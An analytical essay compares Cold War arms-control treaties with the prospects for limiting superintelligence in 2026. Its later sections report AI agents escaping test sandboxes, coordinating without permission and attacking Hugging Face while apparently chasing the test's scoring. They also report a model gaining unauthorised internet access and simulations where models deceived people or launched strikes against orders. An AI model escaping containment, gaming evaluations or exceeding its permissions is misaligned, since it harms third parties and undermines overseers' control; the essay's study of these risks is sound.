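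McNamara told reporters that the tests did not violate the treaty, because the Soviet Union had agreed not to put warheads into "full orbit" and this was only a fraction of one. By the next day, Edward Welsh, executive secretary of the National Aeronautics and Space Council, which advised the president, had pointed out that the treaty does not mention a full orbit. A spacecraft is in orbit once it has the height and speed to go round the Earth, even if a rocket then brings it down early. On his reading, a test without a warhead was lawful, but a flight with one would break the treaty.

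Spurgeon Keeny, of the National Security Council staff, agreed that the lack of evidence of a warhead was the main reason the tests were lawful. The treaty bans putting nuclear weapons into orbit, but not developing or testing a rocket that could carry them. He rejected Welsh's other point, arguing that the treaty was meant to stop a country from keeping bombs overhead in peacetime as a threat, and that this weapon would presumably carry a warhead only in war, as an ordinary missile would. The State Department went further, telling embassies that even a test with a live warhead would be lawful if it did not complete an orbit.

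Welsh's reading fits the treaty's wording better, and Keeny's probably fits its purpose better. The decision was also political. The Space Review attributes it largely to the need for Soviet help in finishing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which mattered far more to Washington. Keeny also worried that accusations the government could not prove would make the Outer Space Treaty look like a propaganda tool. A West German arms control official wondered why the Americans had announced that there was no violation.

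The United States had a fairly good idea of what the Soviet Union was testing, but its officials still argued about whether the Outer Space Treaty allowed it. Better inspection would have shown whether there was a warhead on board, but it would not have settled what counted as an orbit.

The Soviet Union stopped the tests in 1971, having kept the warheads in separate storage throughout. A Russian military report of 1991 attributed the slowdown to the lack of an effective American missile defence, which left little need for a missile that could fly around one. The SALT II treaty of 1979 would have banned the system outright but never entered into force. The Soviet Union nevertheless retired the last of these missiles in the early 1980s. The Outer Space Treaty therefore deserves little credit for ending the programme. Still, no country is known to have put a nuclear weapon into full orbit.

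### The Russian anti-satellite weapon

The Outer Space Treaty's ban on putting nuclear weapons in orbit may soon be broken. In 2024 Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser, said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. President Vladimir Putin denied it. That April, Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution on the subject proposed by Japan and the United States.

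The General Assembly then reaffirmed the ban on 2 December 2024 by 167 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions (Kuramitsu, 2024, *UN Reaffirms Outer Space Treaty*). Its resolution went beyond the 1967 treaty by also calling on states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit. As Keeny had argued, the treaty allows such development. If Russia has built such a weapon but not launched it, it has ignored the resolution but has not clearly broken the treaty.

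Russia proposed to extend the text to all weapons in space and to call for new agreements that countries could reliably verify. It argued that by reaffirming only the old ban, the assembly might seem to approve of all other weapons there. The American ambassador, Bruce Turner, called the proposal an attempt to hijack the resolution. A committee of the assembly rejected the two amendments by 66 votes to 41 and 65 to 42, with 49 abstentions each time. Russia had identified a gap in the law, but its proposal did not answer the accusation.

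The warnings became more urgent in November 2026. *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026) describes a US Defense Intelligence Agency finding that a nuclear weapon in space could suddenly disable or degrade thousands of satellites belonging to many countries and companies. *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) summarises an investigation by three German news organisations, which found that Western intelligence services agreed Russia might launch a nuclear-armed satellite before the end of the year. *Washington warned of a Russian nuclear satellite in 2024* (Zoria, 2026) reports that NATO allies have heard the launch could happen in December.

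Vance's argument does not work for this weapon, because a single one could do enormous damage. Starfish Prime threatened about two dozen satellites. There are now many thousands, about 90 per cent of them in low orbit, and most of their owners have left out radiation protection to save money. Porteous cites a US Defense Threat Reduction Agency study which found that one small nuclear explosion at high altitude could disable every unprotected satellite in low orbit within weeks or months.

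Russia also has a military reason to want this. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) finds that Soviet and later Russian planners included destroying American satellites in their plans for nuclear war. Bombing cities from orbit was a poor substitute for missiles, but a nuclear explosion is very effective against satellites.

It is less clear what Russia would gain by keeping the bomb in orbit. The United States launched Starfish Prime from the ground, and Russia could do the same without breaking the rule on weapons in orbit, though it would break the 1963 test ban. A bomb already in space might give less warning. It would also be a constant threat to other countries' satellites in peacetime, which is close to what Keeny said the treaty was meant to prevent.

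### Could anyone detect a warhead in orbit?

Porteous thinks the remaining obstacles to inspection are mainly political. Governments and companies have flown satellites close to others to examine them, and she writes that modern sensors can detect nuclear material from significant distances. An inspecting satellite might look for gamma rays, which nuclear material emits, or scan its target with X-rays. Porteous also proposes using a method from cryptography so that the inspector learns only whether the satellite carries a warhead. Owners would declare reactors and other nuclear power sources in advance, since these could otherwise cause false alarms.

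She does not say how close the inspector would have to get. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so a detector one kilometre away receives one ten-thousandth of what it would at ten metres. An inspecting satellite might have to stay near its target for a long time to distinguish a weak signal from the natural radiation in space. The target's owner could add shielding, move the target away or complain that the inspecting satellite was about to attack.

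Inspection therefore looks promising for a country that wants to prove its satellite is harmless. It would be much harder if the owner refused to cooperate, though a refusal would itself be suspicious. Secrecy also remains an obstacle. The United States now acknowledges that it has spy satellites, but it has not offered to let Russia scan them.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention failed more seriously. About a year after signing it, Soviet leaders approved a large new programme to develop biological weapons using modern genetics. Much of it operated through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make vaccines and other medical products.

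By the late 1980s the Soviet biological weapons programme employed perhaps 60,000 people at dozens of sites, according to the higher estimates. The American programme that Nixon had closed was far smaller. Soviet scientists worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and tularaemia, among other diseases, and tried to make some germs resistant to antibiotics. A plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year if the government had ordered it to prepare for war.

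The first strong public evidence came from an accident on 2 April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists believed them, including Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had advised Kissinger.

Meselson later led the team that disproved the contaminated meat explanation. In 1992 and 1993 the researchers interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind of the laboratory, and animals had died in villages farther along the same line. Cases caused by contaminated meat would not have followed the wind.

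Outsiders learned about the size of the programme mostly from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments confronted the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, who denied having an offensive programme but agreed to let their experts visit four sites. When the experts visited in January 1991, their hosts answered evasively and kept them out of some rooms. A more senior official, Biopreparat's deputy head Kanatjan Alibekov, defected to the United States in 1992 and later published a book as Ken Alibek.

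Boris Yeltsin, the president of the new Russian state, banned the work in April 1992. In May he acknowledged that military activity had caused the deaths at Sverdlovsk. That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits broke down over access to Russian military laboratories. The United States says Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

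American satellites could photograph Soviet laboratories but could not show what people were growing inside. Countries that suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention could complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union could veto any investigation. Nobody made a formal complaint to the council under the convention until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of supporting biological weapons work in Ukraine. The council rejected Russia's request for an investigation.

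### Why laboratories are hard to inspect

Making germ weapons starts with much the same equipment as making medicines. A factory can grow anthrax in the steel vessels it normally uses to make vaccines or animal feed. It can start from a small sample, produce a dangerous quantity within weeks and then sterilise everything. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, need rare materials and usually large, specialised plants.

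Iraq's biological weapons programme shows that inspection can help uncover violations, but can be slow and incomplete. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors had far stronger powers in Iraq than any country would normally accept. Iraq told them that its factory at Al Hakam made animal feed. The inspectors doubted this, partly because Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, much more than its hospitals needed. Iraq admitted producing biological weapons only in July 1995, after four years of inspections, and disclosed much more after a senior official defected the next month.

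Even a full inspection of a laboratory may not reveal its purpose, because researchers working on defences may have to study how an attacker would spread a germ. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the Central Intelligence Agency had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, without live germs, to learn how well it would work. American officials said the work was defensive. If they had found the same model in a Russian laboratory, they might well have reached a different conclusion.

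### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1968 Britain proposed banning biological weapons, while accepting that verification was not technically possible. The discovery of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes led governments to negotiate a protocol, from 1995, that would have added checks to the convention. Countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories each year, and a new organisation would have visited some of them and investigated alleged violations.

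In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said further changes could not save it. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not help to catch cheats, who could work at undeclared sites. He also argued that visits might expose the secrets of American drug companies and of laboratories preparing defences against germ attacks. George W. Bush was in his first year as president, and his government was also turning against the Kyoto climate agreement and the treaty limiting missile defences.

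The American argument was serious, given how much Soviet officials had hidden from visitors in 1991, but it set a very high standard. Even if inspectors missed some secret laboratories, the protocol's declarations and visits could have made it riskier to hide a weapons programme inside a large civilian organisation such as Biopreparat, because officials would have had to keep a false story consistent for years. The United States also had more secrets to protect than most countries, since it had the largest biological defence programme and many of the biggest drug companies.

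Wan and colleagues blame major powers in general for blocking the protocol. Only the United States openly ended the negotiations, though Russia, China, Iran and others had objected to parts of the text. No comparable draft has come close to agreement since.

The Biological Weapons Convention still relies mainly on voluntary reports, which only about half the parties submit in a typical year. Since 2022, a working group has been trying to strengthen the convention, including its compliance and verification, which are two of the group's seven subjects. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes the group's August 2026 session, which left only five days of negotiations before the group must finish its report.

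Delegates made progress in August on plans for a body to review new science and technology, including how often it would report. They remained divided over transfers of biological materials and equipment. Some countries want easier access for peaceful work, while others want to keep the right to refuse exports that might help someone make weapons. The group is due to send its recommendations to a review conference in 2027. Even if it finishes on time, agreement on a scientific body would not in itself give inspectors the right to enter laboratories.

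### When governments can tolerate an unchecked ban

Vance's argument suggests that a country can accept a ban it cannot fully check if small violations would gain a cheater little and the country would discover large ones in time to respond. Both conditions held for orbital bombardment of cities. A few hidden bombs would not have changed the outcome of a war, and American satellites and radars would probably have detected the launches and construction needed for a large force.

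The second condition did not hold for biological weapons. The Soviet Union hid the extent of a very large programme for more than 15 years. The United States could still accept the convention because it was giving up germ weapons whatever the Soviet Union did.

American behaviour after the accident at Sverdlovsk supports this. Ronald Reagan's government publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention. It expanded research on biological defences and resumed production of chemical weapons, but it did not start making germ weapons again. If officials had thought the Soviet programme gave Moscow a decisive advantage, they would probably have demanded a biological arsenal of their own or considered leaving the convention.

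But they were calm partly because they did not know how large the Soviet programme was. An antibiotic-resistant plague could have killed huge numbers of people whether or not it helped the Soviet Union win a war. Countries without nuclear weapons also had fewer ways to deter an attack, so a threat the United States could tolerate may have been much more dangerous for them.

The rule can also stop holding when technology changes. The Outer Space Treaty still has the same weak checks it had in 1967, when a single hidden bomb in orbit was a minor problem. Such a bomb could do far more harm now because so much of the world's communication and navigation depends on satellites.

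### Did the convention disarm only the honest?

Critics of the Biological Weapons Convention can argue that it disarmed only the countries that kept their word, since the United States gave up its weapons while the Soviet Union built more. The convention may even have encouraged the Soviet programme, because leaders in Moscow could hope to get far ahead in a field their rival had abandoned. It also gave them a respectable reputation that helped them hide the programme.

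The timing weakens this criticism. Nixon had renounced American biological weapons more than two years before the convention opened for signature, and Britain had ended its offensive programme in the 1950s. Without the convention, both countries would probably still have disarmed, and the Soviet Union could have built its weapons without breaking any promise.

Defenders can point to several benefits. The convention forced the Soviet Union to work in secret, which made it harder to train troops with the weapons or openly threaten anyone with them. After Pasechnik defected, it gave Britain and the United States a legal basis for demanding explanations and visits. It may also have discouraged governments without a programme from starting one. Nearly every country now belongs, and none openly claims a right to have germ weapons.

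The last of these benefits is hard to measure. Countries that never built biological weapons might have avoided them because they were unreliable, expensive to use safely or repulsive. Membership did not stop South Africa, which joined in 1975 and ran a secret programme in the 1980s. But an undecided government would have found it easier to start a programme if the weapons had been legal.

The convention was probably worth having, even for the United States, which had already given up almost everything the convention required it to. That judgement would be different if biological weapons had been as important as nuclear ones, because the United States would have kept its promise while its main rival secretly gained a decisive lead. It might not have found out until a defector told it.

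## Would AI powers be giving up something they need?

The United States could tolerate Soviet cheating on biological weapons because it had given up something it did not need. If it agreed to limit AI and China secretly carried on, it might lose a great deal. This is the main reason to doubt that governments would treat AI as they treated biological weapons.

Six conditions made the earlier bans easier: the weapon had little value, it had a substitute, few people at home fought to keep it, only a few governments had to agree, nobody had yet deployed it, and people could see the danger. Hardly any ban met all six. Advanced AI is a poor fit for the conditions on value and domestic support, and a better fit for those on the number of governments and visible danger.

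### What a limit would take away

How much a government gave up would depend on the limit it accepted. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity because both have many civilian uses. They think that banning all AI would be like banning industrialisation in the nineteenth century, and that even a ban on all military uses would be unworkable. They are more hopeful about bans on particular military uses.

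In the autumn of 2026, American politicians and the leaders of an AI company proposed a limit on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks. A government that accepted this limit could keep most or all of its existing AI, but would give up systems it hoped or feared it would have later.

The word "superintelligence" causes confusion because President Donald Trump's administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general. In September 2026 the White House announced that China had agreed to use the term too (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two countries' talks on "super intelligence" are therefore about AI of all kinds, and neither government has offered to stop short of superintelligence in the narrower sense.

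### Commercial and military value

In 1969 American officials could think of few uses for germ weapons, but AI has so many uses that people and companies pay billions of dollars for it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the 2026 quarter, according to The Next Web.

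| | American biological weapons, 1969 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems | $17 billion in one quarter at one company |
| Users | None outside the programme | More than a billion people |
| Main defenders | Army Chemical Corps and, half-heartedly, the Joint Chiefs | Companies, investors, customers and armed forces |
| What the owner would still have | Nuclear weapons | AI below the limit |

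Early nuclear technology is a closer comparison to AI than germ weapons are, since people expected it to be both dangerous and useful. But according to a study of the years 1943 to 1951, excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, the economic value of nuclear technology was still unclear then, and only a few places used it. AI was already a major part of the economy before governments began to discuss limiting it.

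Militaries also want AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes software from defence contractors that assigns tasks to drones and suggests to soldiers how to find and attack a target. Contractors have partnered with leading AI companies to build more such tools. The Pentagon also plans to connect information from all its forces and use AI to sort and analyse it so that commanders can decide faster. The plan includes the communications used to control nuclear weapons.

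Germ weapons were slow to take effect, while AI could save commanders time from the first hour of a war. AI also has uses short of war, such as spying and cyberattacks, where a nuclear arsenal is no help.

Some of this military value is still unproven. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, say countries are still trying to understand how AI fits into their security policy. But uncertainty doesn't necessarily make restraint easier. Lamberth and Scharre note that governments unsure about a new weapon often keep the option of using it. Before the First World War, nobody knew how useful poison gas would be, and Germany tried it during the war to try to break the stalemate.

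### Who would defend it at home

Nixon could close the germ warfare programme by giving orders to his own officials. A president who wanted to limit AI would have to restrain private companies, and would probably need a law from Congress. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison, point out that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while competing companies lead that of AI. They add that the companies may give too little weight to the national interest.

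The Chemical Corps had few allies, and even the armed services were reluctant to buy what it made. AI companies have customers in almost every industry and suppliers that depend on them. Fortune reports that Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. A limit that slowed its growth might leave it unable to pay for what it has ordered, so chip makers, builders of data centres and their lenders would have reason to object.

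But people with a stake in today's AI don't necessarily have a stake in superintelligence. Someone who uses a chatbot to write letters would lose nothing if companies agreed never to build a system far more capable than any human. Most businesses could also keep using the models they have. Investors who have paid for the prospect of much more capable systems would lose most, along with officials who expect those systems to determine the outcome of the next war.

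Some people at AI companies are asking for limits on AI, although they are among those with the most at stake. This is unusual for a lobby, and nobody at Fort Detrick asked for limits on biological weapons. The companies' motives may be mixed. A leading company might welcome a rule that stopped others from overtaking it, much as Britain in 1907 supported a ban on aerial bombing that it expected to restrain its rivals.

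### Could anything take its place?

The United States gave up biological weapons because it could already destroy the same cities with nuclear weapons. AI as a whole has no such substitute. Nuclear weapons cannot replace it for writing software, analysing satellite photographs or finding weaknesses in a rival's computers. They can deter a rival with better AI from invading, but a threat to use them in response to a cyberattack or a rival's economic growth is hard to believe. Leaders might also fear that better AI would help the rival find and destroy their missiles.

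Fujimoto and Benz describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that relies on the threat of sabotage instead. If a country made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. In theory, a government confident that it could do this would not need its own superintelligence, because it could stop anyone else from getting it.

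This would be a risky substitute. The government would have to discover the project in time and damage it badly enough without starting a war. Each side might also mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance. Nixon's advisers knew that their nuclear weapons worked, whereas nobody has shown that sabotage could hold back a determined superpower for long.

If countries gave up only superintelligence, the obvious substitute would be the AI they already have, which can do a great deal. If both sides stopped at the same point, neither would gain an advantage. Oppenheimer's committee made a similar argument against the hydrogen bomb in 1949, but Truman was not willing to rely on it.

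A president today would have more reason for doubt than Truman had. According to the study in AI Safety Fundamentals, more warheads add little strategic value once a country can retaliate after any attack, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. If that is right, a government with weaker AI could never be sure it had enough, and would worry more about a rival's cheating.

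### Two main powers

The number of governments that would need to agree is more encouraging. Lamberth and Scharre argue that arms control was easier in the Cold War because only two superpowers had to agree and other countries could then follow. They add that it becomes harder as a weapon spreads. Fujimoto and Benz report that Kissinger and Allison consider the United States and China the only AI superpowers. A limit on the most capable systems might therefore begin with an agreement between two governments, as the ban on bombs in orbit did.

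Even so, American and Chinese leaders do not control every AI project in their countries as directly as Kennedy and Khrushchev controlled their missile forces. Techniques also spread quickly. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) lists a dispute over distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The United States accuses China of copying American technology this way, which China denies.

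Copying makes it harder to limit AI that already exists, because a small group may be able to imitate a leading model at a fraction of the cost. Copying should matter less for a limit on the most capable systems, because nobody could copy a system above the limit if neither superpower had built one.

Technologies don't always spread as fast as people fear. In 1960 Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by the end of 1964. AI Safety Fundamentals counts only nine that had them in 2023, and four others had given theirs up. But nuclear weapons require rare materials, which are easier to control than software.

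### Rivalry and talks between the United States and China

The two governments agree that AI has risks but are trying hard to beat each other. According to Berkowitz, Trump has said that beating China is what mainly matters in the AI race. After meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington in September 2026, Trump said he was reluctant to add restrictions because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026) quotes Trump as intending to leave regulation "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain "under human control".

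The summit did produce a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. The summit brought no major breakthrough, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from getting worse.

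In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi then met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent explained that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work.

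Bessent said the promise had "nothing to do with competition", which probably explains why the two leaders could make it. Generals do not usually want a machine to start a major war on its own, so each side expected to lose little. The superpowers of the 1960s also began by giving up options they did not much want. The promise could become harder to keep if AI makes fighting so fast that waiting for a human decision puts a government at a real disadvantage.

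American policy is to stay ahead in AI capability. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. Bessent thought China was probably many years behind in making its own chips.

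These restrictions, together with officials urging American companies to stay ahead, are good evidence that the American government considers advanced AI valuable. If officials thought the technology was merely dangerous, they would still try to keep it from a rival, but they would not encourage their own companies to lead in it. A lead can also make restraint harder. In 1970 the United States led in missiles with several warheads and would not give up that lead without getting something in return. A country that is behind has an equally strong reason to refuse a freeze that would keep it behind.

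The official talks still have some value. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for arms control on AI, and recommend confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about military research. The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods fit this advice. But in 1963 Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, worried that many minor agreements would create an illusion of progress, and the same could happen with AI.

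### What countries have already deployed

Lamberth and Scharre think it may be easier to ban weapons that armed forces do not yet rely on. It is much too late to ban AI in general before they rely on it, but perhaps not too late for superintelligence. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, still write about superintelligence as something in the future.

The Antarctic Treaty gives some reason for hope, since it succeeded by leaving existing claims and stations alone. A limit on superintelligence could do the same for every product now on sale. But each new AI model may be a step towards superintelligence, whereas a naval station in Antarctica was not a step towards a missile base. The companies that would have to stop are already running the laboratories and buying the chips they would use to build superintelligence, so they would be giving up the next stage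 of their present work.

Timing alone is not a reliable basis for restraint. Fear of a Soviet hydrogen bomb was enough to make Truman go ahead with an American one, and American and Chinese leaders could reason the same way about superintelligence even if nobody had yet invested in it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The study in AI Safety Fundamentals warned that AI's dangers might be hard to see in advance. Everyone could understand what an atomic bomb had done to Hiroshima, but accidents with AI seemed subtle, theoretical or even fantastic. A more concrete example of the dangers emerged in July 2026.

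OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its AI agents, programs that can carry out long tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to stay in isolated computer environments, but some got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. Nobody had told them to attack another company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without permission and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

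OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Altman describes it as the company's biggest wake-up call in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), and argues that AI companies should investigate and report serious accidents more openly. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was introducing new security rules.

The pause did not prevent another escape. In September a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it now trains such models without live internet access and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. California sued OpenAI in November, arguing that weak safeguards had made the July attack foreseeable.

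The response was faster than most Cold War responses. Nine years passed between the contamination of the Lucky Dragon's crew and the test ban, while OpenAI halted some training within weeks. But that was a company's decision about its own work, and it later resumed the training. Governments have not agreed to stop training any kind of model because of the break-in. The American and Chinese leaders set up their incident channel two months later, and had another reason to want one. If escaped agents attacked a Chinese bank, Beijing might think Washington had ordered it. The Straits Times listed the danger of mistaking an accident for an attack among the open questions before the September summit.

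The break-in also showed that hundreds of AI agents can work together to get into a company's computers, which a military planner may find attractive. Starfish Prime similarly alarmed Kennedy in 1962 but encouraged the Air Force.

Even a much greater shock than the break-in might not be enough. After Hiroshima, American officials seriously proposed that a United Nations authority should own the world's uranium mines and produce all the material for nuclear power. According to AI Safety Fundamentals' extracts, the recent war, the scientists' campaign and widespread fear of atomic attack made such a radical plan possible, but secrecy, muddled policy and worries about security soon undermined support for international control.

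### The argument that nobody can use an AI they cannot control

All this assumes that more capable AI would be valuable to the country that built it, which many people who want limits dispute. They argue that AI is useful only as long as people can control it, and that a superintelligence a government could not control would be dangerous and useless as a weapon. If they are right, a government that agreed not to build one would give up nothing it needed.

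Nixon made a similar point when he called the consequences of germ weapons "potentially uncontrollable". Generals don't want weapons that may harm their own side. A superintelligence could be much harder to control than an epidemic, because it might understand its owner's attempts to stop it and work around them. It would also be closest to its owner's computers, staff and secrets, so its owner might well be the first to suffer.

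Researchers have found some evidence that AI can behave dangerously in command of weapons. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national leaders in a simulated world. All five tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violence or nuclear attack. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested twelve newer models and found that some deceived people without being told to, or launched simulated nuclear strikes against orders. Better reasoning did not solve the problem. Simulations are weak evidence about what armed forces would allow a real system to do, and the models are now old, but a commander would still want to know why some of them disobeyed orders.

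Altman and Brockman go further and argue that obedience may not be enough. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even if developers build perfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that wants what people want it to want, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Officials might still have the right to approve each of its decisions, but approval would become a formality if nobody could follow its reasons or judge whether it was wrong.

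If both superpowers accepted this argument, neither would have much to gain from cheating, and AI would resemble germ weapons more than the hydrogen bomb. Each would still want to watch the other, and more closely than it watched for germ weapons, because a Chinese or American superintelligence that escaped control could harm every country, including those that had kept the agreement.

### Who is asking for limits

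*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the limits on 23 November 2026. *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control* (Outlook Business) reports his view that AI companies cannot deal with the risks alone and need common standards and government help.

A week later, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The limit could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

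They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control, and that every leading AI company should be willing to promise the same. They want shared rules so that careful companies do not fall behind, and they mention that OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". Constantin notes that they did not propose where to set the first limit, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to those that did not. Altman had made a similar appeal in September, when he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt common standards.

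This is a call for conditions on further progress. OpenAI's original statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" for science, medicine and defence against cyberattacks, and acknowledges that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. The company therefore wants to approach the danger slowly and keep the right to continue if its safeguards improve.

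Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to stop sooner. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligence and any system that shows listed warning signs, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department to oversee it. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. The magazine Reason argues in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover much more than its name suggests. If so, its supporters would have to overcome opposition from everyone with a stake in existing AI, as well as from investors in superintelligence.

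The bill has not become law. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) argues that strong AI legislation became much more likely when Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Trump would still have to sign it, unless two-thirds of each house voted to override his veto.

People who build AI are divided as well. Constantin describes a July appeal by 1,134 staff at AI companies, including OpenAI, as one of the calls that led up to Altman and Brockman's proposal. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought it safe to release their companies' strongest internal models. Some believed researchers could fix the problem, while others thought training should stop. These employees know the systems better than almost any politician, and many would lose money if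 development stopped, so their fears deserve some weight.

### Why rivals may still build it

The argument from uncontrollability doesn't settle the matter, because not everyone agrees that control is impossible. OpenAI's leaders expect better safety methods to allow higher limits, while Sanders and Casar want a ban. Bessent talks about keeping human judgement in command of AI but treats American leadership as a form of protection. A September report from the Associated Press, published by ABC News as *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), said that the American and Chinese governments each saw the other as the problem.

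A disagreement about risk can be enough to keep a race going. Suppose two governments would each accept a one-in-twenty chance of losing control of an AI system in return for a decisive advantage. One government's experts put the chance at one in a hundred, so it builds the system. The other's put it at one in five, so it would prefer that nobody built one. But if it stops alone, it still faces its rival's advantage and its rival's possible accident. It may therefore build a system too, although this adds to a risk it already thinks is too high.

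Governments that agreed about the danger could still disagree about where it begins. Biological weapons were hard to control at any scale, so stopping development a little earlier would not have made them reliable. AI, by contrast, may become steadily more useful until it suddenly becomes uncontrollable, and nobody knows where that point is. The best system a country could safely own might be only slightly weaker than one that would escape its control. Rivals would therefore be tempted to get as close to that point as they dared, and each would suspect the other of getting closer.

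This makes a limit with a large safety margin more sensible for the world, but each country would give up more by accepting it. The limit would rule out some systems that people could have controlled, and the armed forces and companies would know that. Nixon's advisers didn't face this choice, because they thought hardly any amount of anthrax was worth keeping.

Reciprocity may help governments keep to an AI agreement. Lamberth and Scharre find that governments keep agreements mainly because they fear others will respond in kind, and they quote the political scientist James Morrow's conclusion that "unilateral restraint is rare". A government that exceeded an agreed AI limit could expect its rival to follow, which would leave both in greater danger. But this deters cheating only if the rival would discover the violation before the new system gave the cheater a lead too large to close.

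### Signs that a government sees AI as a liability

The clearest sign would be a government stopping its own most capable project without waiting for its rival, as Nixon did with germ weapons. By the start of December 2026, neither Trump nor Xi had offered anything similar. OpenAI's pauses come closest, since the company held back its own work to avoid a danger that work posed. But it resumed once it had better safeguards, so it evidently still thought the next model was worth having.

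Private military advice would reveal more than speeches. If generals told their president that they could not trust a more capable system and did not want to buy it, superintelligence would begin to look like the biological weapons that Fort Detrick developed but could not persuade the military to want. Historians may have to wait decades for records of that advice, but outsiders can watch what armed forces order and whether they turn down the newest models for reasons other than price.

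American policy towards China is another clue. If officials in Washington thought a Chinese superintelligence would mostly endanger China and its neighbours, they would have good reason to share the best methods of controlling AI, and to slow their own companies in return for a Chinese slowdown. If they thought it would help China win, they would concentrate on denying China chips. In November 2026 they were promising some cooperation while doing a good deal to restrict China's access to chips.

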